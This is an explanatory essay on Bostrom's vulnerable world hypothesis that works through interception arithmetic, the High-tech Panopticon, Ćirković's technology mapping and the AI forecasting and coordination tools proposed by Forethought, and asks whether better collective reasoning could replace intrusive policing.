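# Whether better collective reasoning is enough protection against easily weaponized technologies

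## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the question it raises

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves well away from its present state of limited policing and limited global governance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its standard formulation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

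To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", which prompted him to think of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, which he calls "easy nukes", someone could make a bomb by putting together a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

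Szilard's position is then close to hopeless. Telling other physicists why they must stop publishing would spread the secret, but few would stop without knowing the reason. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Suppose that he and Albert Einstein win over President Roosevelt, as they really did, and that the government manages to ban nuclear physics outside guarded facilities. Expelled students and professors would try to guess the reason for the ban. Some would guess right, and some of those would want to impress their friends by telling them. Spies and foreign physicists would spread the secret further. Seizing the ingredients would work no better, because no modern society can do without metal and scraps of glass would lie about for a long time.

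Extortionists, nihilists, people with a grievance and the merely curious blow up many cities. The survivors live without electricity or glass, among informants and police raids, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as the survivors' descendants relearn how to make sheet glass and electric current.

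The story is weak evidence about the future, since physics did not work that way, and whether any comparably easy means of destruction exists is an empirical question. But it does make the history of nuclear weapons less reassuring. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is known to have had one. Treaties and anti-proliferation work deserve part of the credit, but the difficulty of making fissile material made their task much easier.

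### The hypothesis in exact terms

Bostrom's formal statement of the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will sooner or later gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines both "devastation" and "semi-anarchic default condition" precisely.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands, and it has three features:

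1. Limited preventive policing. Preventive policing is monitoring and interception that stops a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. No state can do this reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Every well-run state tries to prevent murder, and murders still happen.
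2. Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all where a state thinks its vital security is at stake.
3. A wide range of human motives. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom's term for these few is the apocalyptic residual.

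Devastation means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The economic threshold is also far worse than the Great Depression, when, by an estimate Bostrom cites, world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

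He notes that the hypothesis could set the bar at human extinction, but he sets it lower because he wants to use it to consider whether staying in the semi-anarchic condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. A person who deeply distrusts government surveillance might still accept much more of it to prevent the periodic destruction of whole regions.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. People might stop or redirect the development of the dangerous capability (the hypothesis's "if"), or they might change the condition that makes the capability so deadly (its "unless"). A vulnerability can also end. In the easy nukes story, the danger begins with the discovery and would end if somebody invented an affordable way to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, and people don't forget how to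 build the bomb, the world stays vulnerable permanently. A security measure that makes sense for ten years of vulnerability may not make sense if the vulnerability never ends.

### Four types of vulnerability, and why one of them is the hard case

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, so that well-meaning people devastate civilization by accident.
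- In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would probably devastate civilization by default.
- In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, typically states, can cause devastation and have incentives to do it, as they would if whoever launched a nuclear strike first could expect to escape retaliation.
- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.

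Easily weaponized technologies belong to Type-1, the type against which better judgement is hardest to rely on. In the two Type-2 cases, normally motivated people and governments cause the damage by responding to bad incentives. The danger would shrink if they could agree on rules that changed those incentives and trust each other to keep them. In a Type-0 case, nobody wants the outcome, but people lack a piece of knowledge. Better forecasting and bargaining would clearly help with both types. With Type-1, almost everybody may already agree that the act is monstrous, but their agreement does not stop the few who want to commit it.

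The types can overlap. If one state declines to police a technology that could kill billions, other states face an international coordination problem as well as the original one. But a Type-1 danger still comes from a small number of people who take no part in the consensus.

How few people it takes to devastate civilization depends on how much harm each of them can do. Bostrom compares two scenarios that differ only in the weapon produced. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. A well-resourced terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom thinks the scenario might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team can spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions after release at a single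 point. One success anywhere would be enough, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. He points out that both Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect active in the 1990s, and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a thousand teams in the world have the necessary skill, and that each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of making the attempt and succeeding. The chance of at least one success in a given year is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, and over five years it passes 99 per cent. If the weapon is the nuclear device, there would be about one small explosion a year, which would be horrifying but would kill far fewer than 1.2 billion people. At the same odds, the biological agent would end civilization as we know it, most likely in the first year or two.

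So a technology can reach the Type-1 threshold by two routes. It can be moderately easy to use and do extreme harm, like the agent above, or it can be extremely easy to use and do moderate harm each time, like the bomb made of glass and metal. On the second route, no single attacker could bring down civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and carrying them undetected to hundreds of cities would be very hard even if each bomb is simple. But hundreds of separate people might each destroy one city without planning together or even knowing of one another. A protective scheme that stops nine attackers in ten would therefore save most of the cities in the second case, but might save nobody in the first.

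### What collective reasoning is, and what it would have to be enough for

Collective reasoning is how a society forecasts, deliberates and reaches shared decisions, with or without AI. Foresight lets people see a dangerous technology coming and judge how dangerous it is. Deliberation lets them weigh possible responses, hear objections and settle on something most of them can accept. Coordination gets laboratories, companies and governments to act on the decision, and to keep acting on it when one of them could gain by cheating. A society can be good at one of these and bad at another. During the Cold War, both superpowers understood that nuclear war could destroy them, but after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

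Michael Nielsen argues in a 2025 talk that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence lies in the power it would confer and in the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, whether or not a system ever escapes human control. If he is right, AI could help create the vulnerabilities that Bostrom describes.

Others hope that AI will improve the response. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, proposes faster work on AI forecasting, fact-checking, automated negotiation and systems that verify compliance with treaties. Forethought's later series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), describes such tools more concretely. One would answer a typed question about the future with a probability as good as the best human forecasters could give. Another would help a group quickly find where its members agree and differ. A third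 would act as a trusted intermediary, checking that the parties to a deal keep their word without exposing their secrets. These designs are not evidence that people would use the tools well. Forethought also warns that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power, or could commit humanity to certain choices before it is wise enough to make them. The second danger is a form of lock-in, in which a political order becomes so entrenched that nobody can correct or replace it.

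Whether all this is "enough" depends on what it has to be enough for, and there are three candidates.

The most ambitious claim is that collective reasoning could *replace* intrusive prevention. On this view, a society that foresees, deliberates and coordinates well enough does not need to watch its citizens closely, because it has avoided the dangerous capability, built a defence against it, or restricted access to an essential ingredient. Policing stays limited, so the first feature of the semi-anarchic condition remains. This standard is demanding, and in the bio-doom scenario a single oversight could be fatal.

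A weaker claim is that collective reasoning could make prevention less intrusive. Somebody would still monitor for weapons but would see much less of everything else. Bostrom discusses this possibility as "structured transparency", technical and institutional design that gives each party only the information it legitimately needs. He adds that such a system could require several independent parties to consent before it operates.

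The third claim is that collective reasoning could make strong powers legitimate and limited. The powers may be as intrusive as before, but the public has authorized them after a fair hearing, independent bodies can check their use, and they end when the danger does. Bostrom's argument does not require any of this. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a standard of legitimacy that the hypothesis does not provide.

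For DNA synthesis, for example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that members of the public would not own synthesis machines. If researchers foresaw a dangerous use of the machines and agreed not to develop the methods that would make it easy, and this worked so well that nobody had to monitor anything, collective reasoning would have replaced prevention. If the companies screened orders by a method that revealed only the dangerous ones, collective reasoning would have softened prevention. If inspectors could search any laboratory they liked, under a law that a legislature had debated in public and had to renew every two years, collective reasoning would at most have made prevention legitimate, because the debate would not make the searches less intrusive.

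Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than its reputation as a plea for mass surveillance suggests. He calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it unreasonable, given the evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He says his analysis gives a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says little about the case against such powers and warns readers not to infer from this that the case is weak.

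There are five positions on the problem. Bostrom holds that only greatly expanded policing and global governance, which at the extreme could mean a wearable camera on every citizen, would give civilization a general ability to survive black balls, though narrower measures can help in particular fields. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that societies can identify the black balls and avoid developing them. Supporters of differential technological development would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Opponents of mass surveillance consider the proposed powers a grave danger in themselves, and Ćirković supports their case by suggesting that totalitarian repression radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual.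 Advocates of privacy-preserving monitoring, including Forethought, think that AI could check whether people are building weapons without the usual loss of privacy.

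## Why Bostrom holds that good judgement is not enough

Bostrom argues by elimination. By his definition, a black ball devastates civilization only if technology keeps developing and the semi-anarchic condition persists. That gives four ways to make the world safe: restrict technological development, change human motives so that nobody wants to cause destruction, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He argues that the first two fail as general solutions, as do several narrower measures, including secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and risk assessment, which leaves policing and governance.

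A general solution would protect civilization against every kind of black ball, including those nobody has imagined. Much of the argument's force comes from this high standard. Good judgement appears on the list of measures only as caution and risk assessment. But a society's forecasts and deliberations would also guide how it used the other measures, so Bostrom's reasons for rejecting each measure also bear on what collective reasoning could achieve.

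### Giving up dangerous technology

Halting all technological development would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing things. Bostrom considers this unrealistic. He adds that such a halt would leave humanity permanently stagnant, which he counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

Bostrom is more open to giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Any method that produces weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant makes proliferation easier, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He also endorses differential technological development. He rejects the argument that somebody else will make a discovery anyway, because research that could not change the date of a discovery would be a waste of money. Even a month's delay can matter if a technology remains dangerous until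 a defence exists.

Bostrom's reservation is that delay is only temporary. Some defences may be much harder to develop than the weapons they are meant to stop, and attackers might keep the advantage even after civilization has developed nearly everything feasible. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, raises the more immediate difficulty that markets undersupply protection whose benefits everyone shares. He finds that Bostrom does not solve the problem of making safety profitable.

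Ćirković thinks that Bostrom dismisses relinquishment too fast. He writes that a driver whose car breaks down could say that repairing a car "in its general form" looks hopeless, since a modern car has tens of thousands of parts. But a sensible driver goes to a mechanic, who knows the car well enough to find the part that failed. The analogy is fair within limits, but Bostrom already accepts that people should give up selected technologies. The two disagree about how much anyone could know about a technology before it exists. If people could identify every dangerous invention in advance, selective relinquishment would be close to a general solution, but otherwise it would protect only against the dangers they had identified.

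Nielsen argues that dangerous new weapons seldom turn up by chance; people find them because better understanding helps them see where to look. If so, the urn is a poor model, and researchers may be able to foresee some dangers. But the understanding that lets a careful researcher foresee a weapon would also help someone who wants to build it.

### Changing what people want

The second route is to shrink the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom points out that with some Type-1 technologies, a single willing and able person anywhere would be enough to cause devastation. Reducing the number of such people would then not prevent it unless the number reached zero. In "easy nukes", devastation might require a willing person in each of several hundred cities, which he still regards as a very low bar.

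Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. He gives the assumption behind this figure but not the calculation, so the one that follows is a reconstruction.

If R people are willing to attack, and a particular technology needs N attackers to cause devastation, civilization falls when R is at least as large as N. Halving R therefore saves civilization only when N is more than half of R but no more than R. If N is smaller, the remaining attackers are still enough, and if N is larger, there were never enough.

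Nobody knows N for a technology that does not exist yet. Bostrom proposes a log-uniform prior, which treats every order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that N is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. A factor of two covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude. If the plausible values of N at or below the present R span three orders of magnitude, halving R removes 0.3/3 of the risk, or 10 per cent. If they span six, it removes 5 per cent. Bostrom's illustration runs from a weapon with which an average person could kill a million people to one with which he could kill everybody alive. With 8 billion people that range is 3.9 orders of magnitude, so halving R removes 7.7 per cent of the risk.

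The same mathematics appears in work on research funding. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers problems so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate even roughly how much effort they need. If a solution could plausibly cost anywhere from x to y, the chance of having solved the problem after spending z is log(z/x)/log(y/x), so each doubling of spending adds the same amount to the chance of success. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the series, concludes that expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Similarly, in Bostrom's estimate, each halving of the number of attackers reduces the risk by the same amount.

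The Global Priorities Project also warns that the assumption is never exactly true and can fail badly when people know something about the limits of the problem. The warning applies here, because if a pathogen needs only one release, N is known to be 1, and cutting the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 does not lower the risk in this model. If experts knew that N lay between a tenth of R and R, halving R would remove 30 per cent of the risk. Deeper cuts also achieve much more than one would expect from the headline figure. Over Bostrom's range of 3.9 orders of magnitude, reducing the residual by 90 per cent would remove about a quarter of the risk, and reducing it by 99 per cent would remove about half. Bostrom doubts that any programme could achieve such reductions without re-engineering human nature worldwide.

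A larger gap in the model is that it ignores time. In the earlier example, a thousand teams gave a 63 per cent chance of a fatal attack within a year, and 500 teams would give 39 per cent. Over five years the benefit nearly disappears, with the chance falling only from more than 99 per cent to 92 per cent. Halving the residual could therefore meaningfully delay an attack even where it barely changes the eventual outcome, and the delay is worth having if somebody uses it to build a defence.

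Bostrom concedes that screening could make a real difference in the first few years of a new technology, if only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it at first. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess their staff, and this kind of screening has become more important since the anthrax attacks of 2001. He notes two weaknesses in the existing rules. Without global coordination, a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules. The rules also still focus on samples of microorganisms, although knowledge and equipment increasingly matter more.

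### Secrecy, materials and deterrence

Secrecy fails as a general solution because other people can make the same discovery independently. It is also hard to keep a secret that many people share. If a hundred researchers know of a dangerous result and each has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it for reasons that seem good to them, the chance that at least one will publish is over 99 per cent. Bostrom and two co-authors named this problem the unilateralist's curse in earlier work.

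Bostrom's historical examples of attempts to suppress information are mostly discouraging. Under an American law of 1951, defence agencies can block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but the law does not apply to an inventor who never seeks a patent. American agencies tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Scientists' debate over whether to publish certain experiments on avian flu may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Bostrom concedes that this record is biased, since a successful effort to suppress a discovery might leave no public trace.

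Controlling materials works well against some threats. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, worried publicly about how simple a crude bomb could be. He discussed it with the writer John McPhee but held back the details. According to Nielsen, a physicist named Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design anyway. A would-be bomber still needed plutonium, though, and states control its distribution and no easy way to produce it is known. In the "easy nukes" scenario, that last barrier would be missing.

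Deterrence fails almost by definition, because even certain punishment would not stop everyone in the apocalyptic residual. It could still stop extortionists and others who want to enjoy the proceeds, which would reduce the number of attackers.

### What risk assessment can and cannot do

Risk assessment is the item on the list closest to collective reasoning, and Bostrom writes that it "could lower the risk only if it led to some other countermeasure being implemented."

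This is hard to dispute, because a correct forecast that a certain pathogen will soon be easy to make does not by itself make any potential attacker less dangerous. Somebody has to believe the forecast, decide what to do about it, and then do something that works. Suppose, with invented figures, that forecasters spot 90 per cent of dangers, governments act on 50 per cent of the warnings, and 40 per cent of their measures succeed. Society then escapes 18 per cent of the dangers it faces. Perfect forecasting would raise that to only 20 per cent, whereas doubling the success rate of the measures would raise it to 36 per cent. Forecasting tools like those Forethought proposes would help forecasters spot more dangers, and might lead governments to act on more warnings if people found the warnings more convincing. They could make the measures more successful only by helping people to choose or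 invent better ones.

This limitation applies only to dangers that come from malice. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations. They indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed this. Had the calculations shown that the air would certainly burn, the people who learned of the danger could have called off the test, and none of them wanted to end life on Earth. With an easily made weapon, someone who wants to cause harm can use it even if everyone else heeds the assessment.

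Assessments can also be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would add nothing to the yield. Even a correct assessment can do harm. Bostrom points out that studying a danger can produce information that attackers want.

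Countermeasures also depend on judgement, though Bostrom does not discuss this. No countermeasure aimed at a particular weapon works unless someone has assessed that weapon. A company that screens DNA orders has to know which sequences to refuse, and a police force that watches for preparations has to know what they look like. Judgement therefore still matters, but his remark does mean that collective reasoning can replace surveillance only by leading people to some other measure that is good enough. By ruling out the alternatives, Bostrom means to show that no such measure exists in the worst cases.

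### How reliable interception would have to be

Once the dangerous knowledge is public and the ingredients are widely available, the remaining defence is to stop attackers while they are preparing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a group that no punishment would deter. He cites no study for this, and the true number of people who are both willing and able could be far smaller, but his estimate is useful for seeing how demanding the task could become.

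In a population of 8 billion, one person in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose that each makes one attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a single success is fatal. If the police stop each attempt with probability p, civilization survives with probability p^8000. For even odds of survival, p has to be about 99.991 per cent, or one miss in roughly 11,500 attempts. If the police stopped each attempt with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance of survival would be about one in 3,000.

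| Number of attackers | Interception rate needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 99.991 per cent |
| 4,000 | 99.983 per cent |
| 80 | 99.1 per cent |
| 8 | 91.7 per cent |

Halving the number of attackers hardly changes the share of attempts the police must stop, but reducing it a hundredfold or a thousandfold lowers that share a great deal, and at the bottom of the table the required rate is no longer superhuman. An even chance of survival is also too low a target. For a 99 per cent chance against 8,000 attackers, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

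The figures depend just as heavily on the weapon. Suppose the same 8,000 people each had a bomb that would kill a million. Stopping 85 per cent of them would limit deaths to about 1.2 billion, which is Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. Stopping 99 per cent would limit deaths to 80 million, which would be the worst atrocity in history, but civilization would probably survive. Prevention needs to be nearly perfect only if a single successful attack is enough to devastate civilization.

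### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes one form such policing might take, a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

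Bostrom says he chose the sinister names as a reminder that a state could use the system for other purposes. He includes some safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, the system can withhold faces and names until investigators need them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymized recording, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of them think it warrants investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. False alarms and abuse would remain serious dangers in any version.

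He estimates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself at that price through savings on ordinary crime, police, courts and prisons.

When Bostrom wrote this in 2019, interpreting the recordings was the expensive part, but that is changing. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, notes that people can now ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimates that AI could process the footage from all 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States for $30 billion a year. He assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens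 per frame (tokens are the units of data that AI companies charge for) and a price of ten cents per million tokens.

That works out at about $315 per camera, so even a freedom tag that sent only one frame every ten seconds would cost more than twice Bostrom's $140. One that sent a frame every second would cost about $3,150. But Patel also expects the price of a given level of AI capability to keep falling tenfold each year. If he is right, the cost of processing one frame per second would drop below $140 within two years. This rough calculation leaves out the cost of the tags, data transmission and officers, and it doesn't account for accuracy. Software that answers questions about a video correctly most of the time is far less accurate than software that misses only one attacker in 11,500.

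### Why every state must take part, and why beforehand

Suppose the system works perfectly in every country except one, which has 1 per cent of the world's population. If one person in a million is a potential attacker, that country has 80. If a single success is fatal and the country's police stop 90 per cent of attempts, the world's chance of survival is about one in 4,600, however good the policing is elsewhere. If they stop 99 per cent, it is still only 45 per cent.

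Bostrom concludes that if one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without continuous surveillance or something equally reliable. He compares a state that refused, even an otherwise admirable one whose constitution guarantees privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that the danger to its neighbours would be much greater. He asks for global governance as well as policing because someone has to be able to make every state participate.

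Better collective reasoning can help more with states than with the attackers themselves. States can negotiate, verify one another's conduct and respond to incentives, and a well-designed agreement might persuade a reluctant government to join without coercion. But Bostrom doubts that states can reach agreement quickly enough. Governments need time to explain why they want an agreement, answer objections, negotiate terms and build institutions, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. He acknowledges that states dealt successfully with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol, but he gives more weight to their failure to abolish nuclear weapons after decades of obvious danger.

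Because time may be short, Bostrom also says that the capacity for policing may have to exist before the discovery that makes it necessary. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a paper, and a popular blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might then have only days or hours to respond. Building the High-tech Panopticon would take many years, and winning political support would take longer. The available time could even be negative, if people could plausibly deny the danger or if officials could not explain it without giving the method away. One answer would be to build the system early and keep it mostly switched off, though it would still bring some of the same dangers as an active one.

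The argument from timing depends on societies getting little warning, and whether they do is an empirical question. A government could start with limited measures and add to them as the danger grew if dangerous technologies usually became easier to use over a decade or more, but not if they arrived in a week.

### How much the elimination proves

Bostrom's argument succeeds against the strong claim that forecasting, deliberation and voluntary restraint could replace intensive policing whatever anybody invents. They could not replace it in "easy nukes", where the method is public and the ingredients are in every house. But a measure that is not a general solution can still remove most of the danger. Suppose that ten black balls are equally likely, and that eight of them each require a rare ingredient that governments can control. Controlling materials would then eliminate 80 per cent of the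 risk but still fail Bostrom's test because of the other two. Nobody knows whether the real proportions are anything like this, and his argument does not depend on them.

Another weakness is that Bostrom mostly assesses the measures one at a time, whereas a government would combine them. If background checks in laboratories, screening of DNA orders and tip-offs from colleagues each independently stopped 96 per cent of attackers, together they would stop about 99.994 per cent, which is better than the rate needed for even odds of stopping all of 8,000 people. Real barriers are seldom independent, because an attacker clever enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. A technology that needs no laboratory and no DNA order would also bypass the first two. Still, the measures might be adequate in combination even though each is inadequate alone.

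The remaining option would not work in every case either. Bostrom says that whether the police could intercept an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. If making the weapon looks just like cooking dinner, having everyone wear a camera will not help much. He claims only that a state making full use of existing technology could deal with "a considerable chunk" of the possible Type-1 vulnerabilities, and that universal surveillance and effective global governance together would handle most vulnerabilities of all types. The other measures on his list could do less, but the difference is only one of degree.

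Bostrom therefore suggests that it might be prudent to start protecting civilization with partial solutions in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, governments could track important materials and equipment, monitor scientists in laboratories, require suppliers to know their customers, expand background checks and protect whistleblowers. Funders could ask whether a line of research would help bioterrorists, and put more money into outbreak monitoring and air filtration. He cautions that such measures cover only some scenarios and might work only temporarily.

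These measures can work without putting a camera on every citizen, but they all require somebody to decide which fields, materials and experiments are dangerous enough to deserve attention, preferably before an attacker identifies them.

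## The case for finding dangerous technologies in advance

Ćirković thinks that researchers could identify dangerous technologies systematically, and much earlier than they do now. He accepts Bostrom's urn as a thought experiment but finds blind drawing too crude a picture of real invention. He points out that the three features of the semi-anarchic condition matter only after a dangerous technology exists, when somebody may want to use it and the police and governments may be unable to stop them. Invention is just as ungoverned, and he asks why a society should wait for a threat to appear before acting.

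Ćirković proposes instead to identify dangerous technologies, the black balls in the urn, before anyone develops them. Researchers would first chart which technologies depend on which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. They would then assess the dangers and protection each branch could bring. Finally, society would suppress the most dangerous ones, if possible by never developing them. He thinks the first two steps are worth taking even if nobody is ready to take the third.

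### Whether anyone could draw the map

Ćirković argues that technology is easier to map than art or abstract science. Even an invention that seems to come from one engineer's sudden inspiration has to go through development and testing, and engineers can usually explain each step in terms of existing technologies or ones close to them. For inventions further off, he points to exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and human scientists could plausibly reach. He takes his picture of the finished map from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes* (2005), whose heroine searches a database of every technology. When she pulls out one invention, everything it requires comes up with it.

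He admits that real research is far from this. One of his examples, a method that researchers have applied in the aerospace industry, scores options against several conflicting criteria and allows for imprecise answers. That may help a company plan its research, but it is a long way from showing a government which branch of biology leads to a weapon.

Critics might reply that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map, and that a technology nobody has predicted so far probably has weak links to existing knowledge. Ćirković answers with a list of things that eminent people wrongly declared impossible. Auguste Comte thought that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that anyone who calls the mapping impossible bears the burden of proof.

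His examples also weaken his argument. Wright got a technological forecast badly wrong in the field he knew best. Nielsen gives the more worrying case of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, but said that the atomic bomb would never go off. If experts can be this wrong about a device that their own government is building, a map of future technologies could easily mark a dangerous one as safe. The sceptic may not be able to prove that mapping is impossible, but a government would need evidence that a map worked before relying on it instead of policing.

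Ćirković offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's framework and says that it may not be enough to stabilize civilization. He grants that it could fall under Bostrom's own category of caution and risk assessment, and that an unlucky world might need something like the High-tech Panopticon. He asks how much people could achieve before resorting to that. Foresight would replace intrusive policing for any danger that people found in time and left alone.

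### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom formulated the principle of differential technological development in 2002. It gives priority to slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that protect against risks from nature or from other technologies. This is less demanding than leaving a technology undeveloped forever, which is difficult. Even someone who believes that every possible technology will eventually be developed can accept the principle, because the order of development still matters.

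Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon will become feasible in 2035 and a defence against it in 2040, and that each year in between carries a 10 per cent chance of a fatal attack. The chance of getting through all five years is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. If people delay the weapon by two years and bring the defence forward by two, only one dangerous year remains and the chance rises to 90 per cent, even though the weapon has not been permanently prevented. Bostrom adds that delay can also help if civilization is getting better at handling dangerous technologies.

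But people can choose the order of inventions only if they have some idea of what is coming. Bostrom concedes that the principle makes no sense for his original urn, where each colour is a complete surprise, so he changes the metaphor. The balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour. Elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling out one ball drags others along. The urn might be long and narrow, since a society has to reach some inventions before others and is unlikely to have jet planes and flint axes at once. An urn like this is close to a tech tree, so the two philosophies of invention differ less than Ćirković's criticism suggests.

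Technologies that could lead to dangerous inventions are harder to judge than those that are dangerous themselves. Almost everyone can see that bioweapons research is dangerous, but DNA synthesis machines have many good uses and also make it easier to build a pathogen. Bostrom advises people to think twice before speeding up such enabling technologies, and to promote technologies that are mainly protective, such as methods for detecting secret weapons programmes. To apply this advice in less obvious cases, somebody has to work out what each invention would make possible two or three steps later.

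### How AI could help

The 2025 Forethought article on AI tools by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt sorts the useful applications into three clusters. Epistemic tools help people see challenges coming and think of responses. Coordination tools help them agree on a response. Risk-targeted applications deal with particular dangers directly, for example by screening DNA orders for pandemic viruses or detecting an outbreak early enough to contain it. Having a separate cluster for these means that Forethought does not expect foresight and agreement to protect anyone by themselves, just as Bostrom does not expect risk assessment to. The later series of design sketches covers only the epistemic and coordination tools.

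The most relevant of these is a forecasting tool, which Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes. If an official asks whether people will soon be able to make dangerous DNA at home, the tool first turns this into several precise questions, such as what a desktop DNA synthesizer will cost in 2030 and how long a strand it will be able to make. For each question, a model trained for forecasting looks up similar past cases, searches for other evidence and produces a probability. The tool then puts the results into a form the official can use, explains how the precise questions may differ from what the official had in mind, and gives a warning if its record on such topics is poor.

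Forecasting suits this kind of development because the questions eventually have answers. Developers can score a system's predictions and train it on the results, or test it on old data that ends at a certain date. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, though this depends on the kind of question tested. It also admits that their calibration is inconsistent, so events they call 80 per cent likely may not happen 80 per cent of the time. The problem is worst for new kinds of question, such as one about the first black ball, where past cases help least.

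AI could also help trace the links between technologies. Ćirković expects computation-heavy models to become more important in forecasting, though he does not design one. Forethought's 2025 article suggests software that carries each new piece of information through a database and flags where strategy might need to change. If a paper removed an obstacle in a tech tree, such software could flag every dangerous branch beyond it. Human experts could do the same in principle, but nobody reads every paper in biology, let alone checks each one against every other field.

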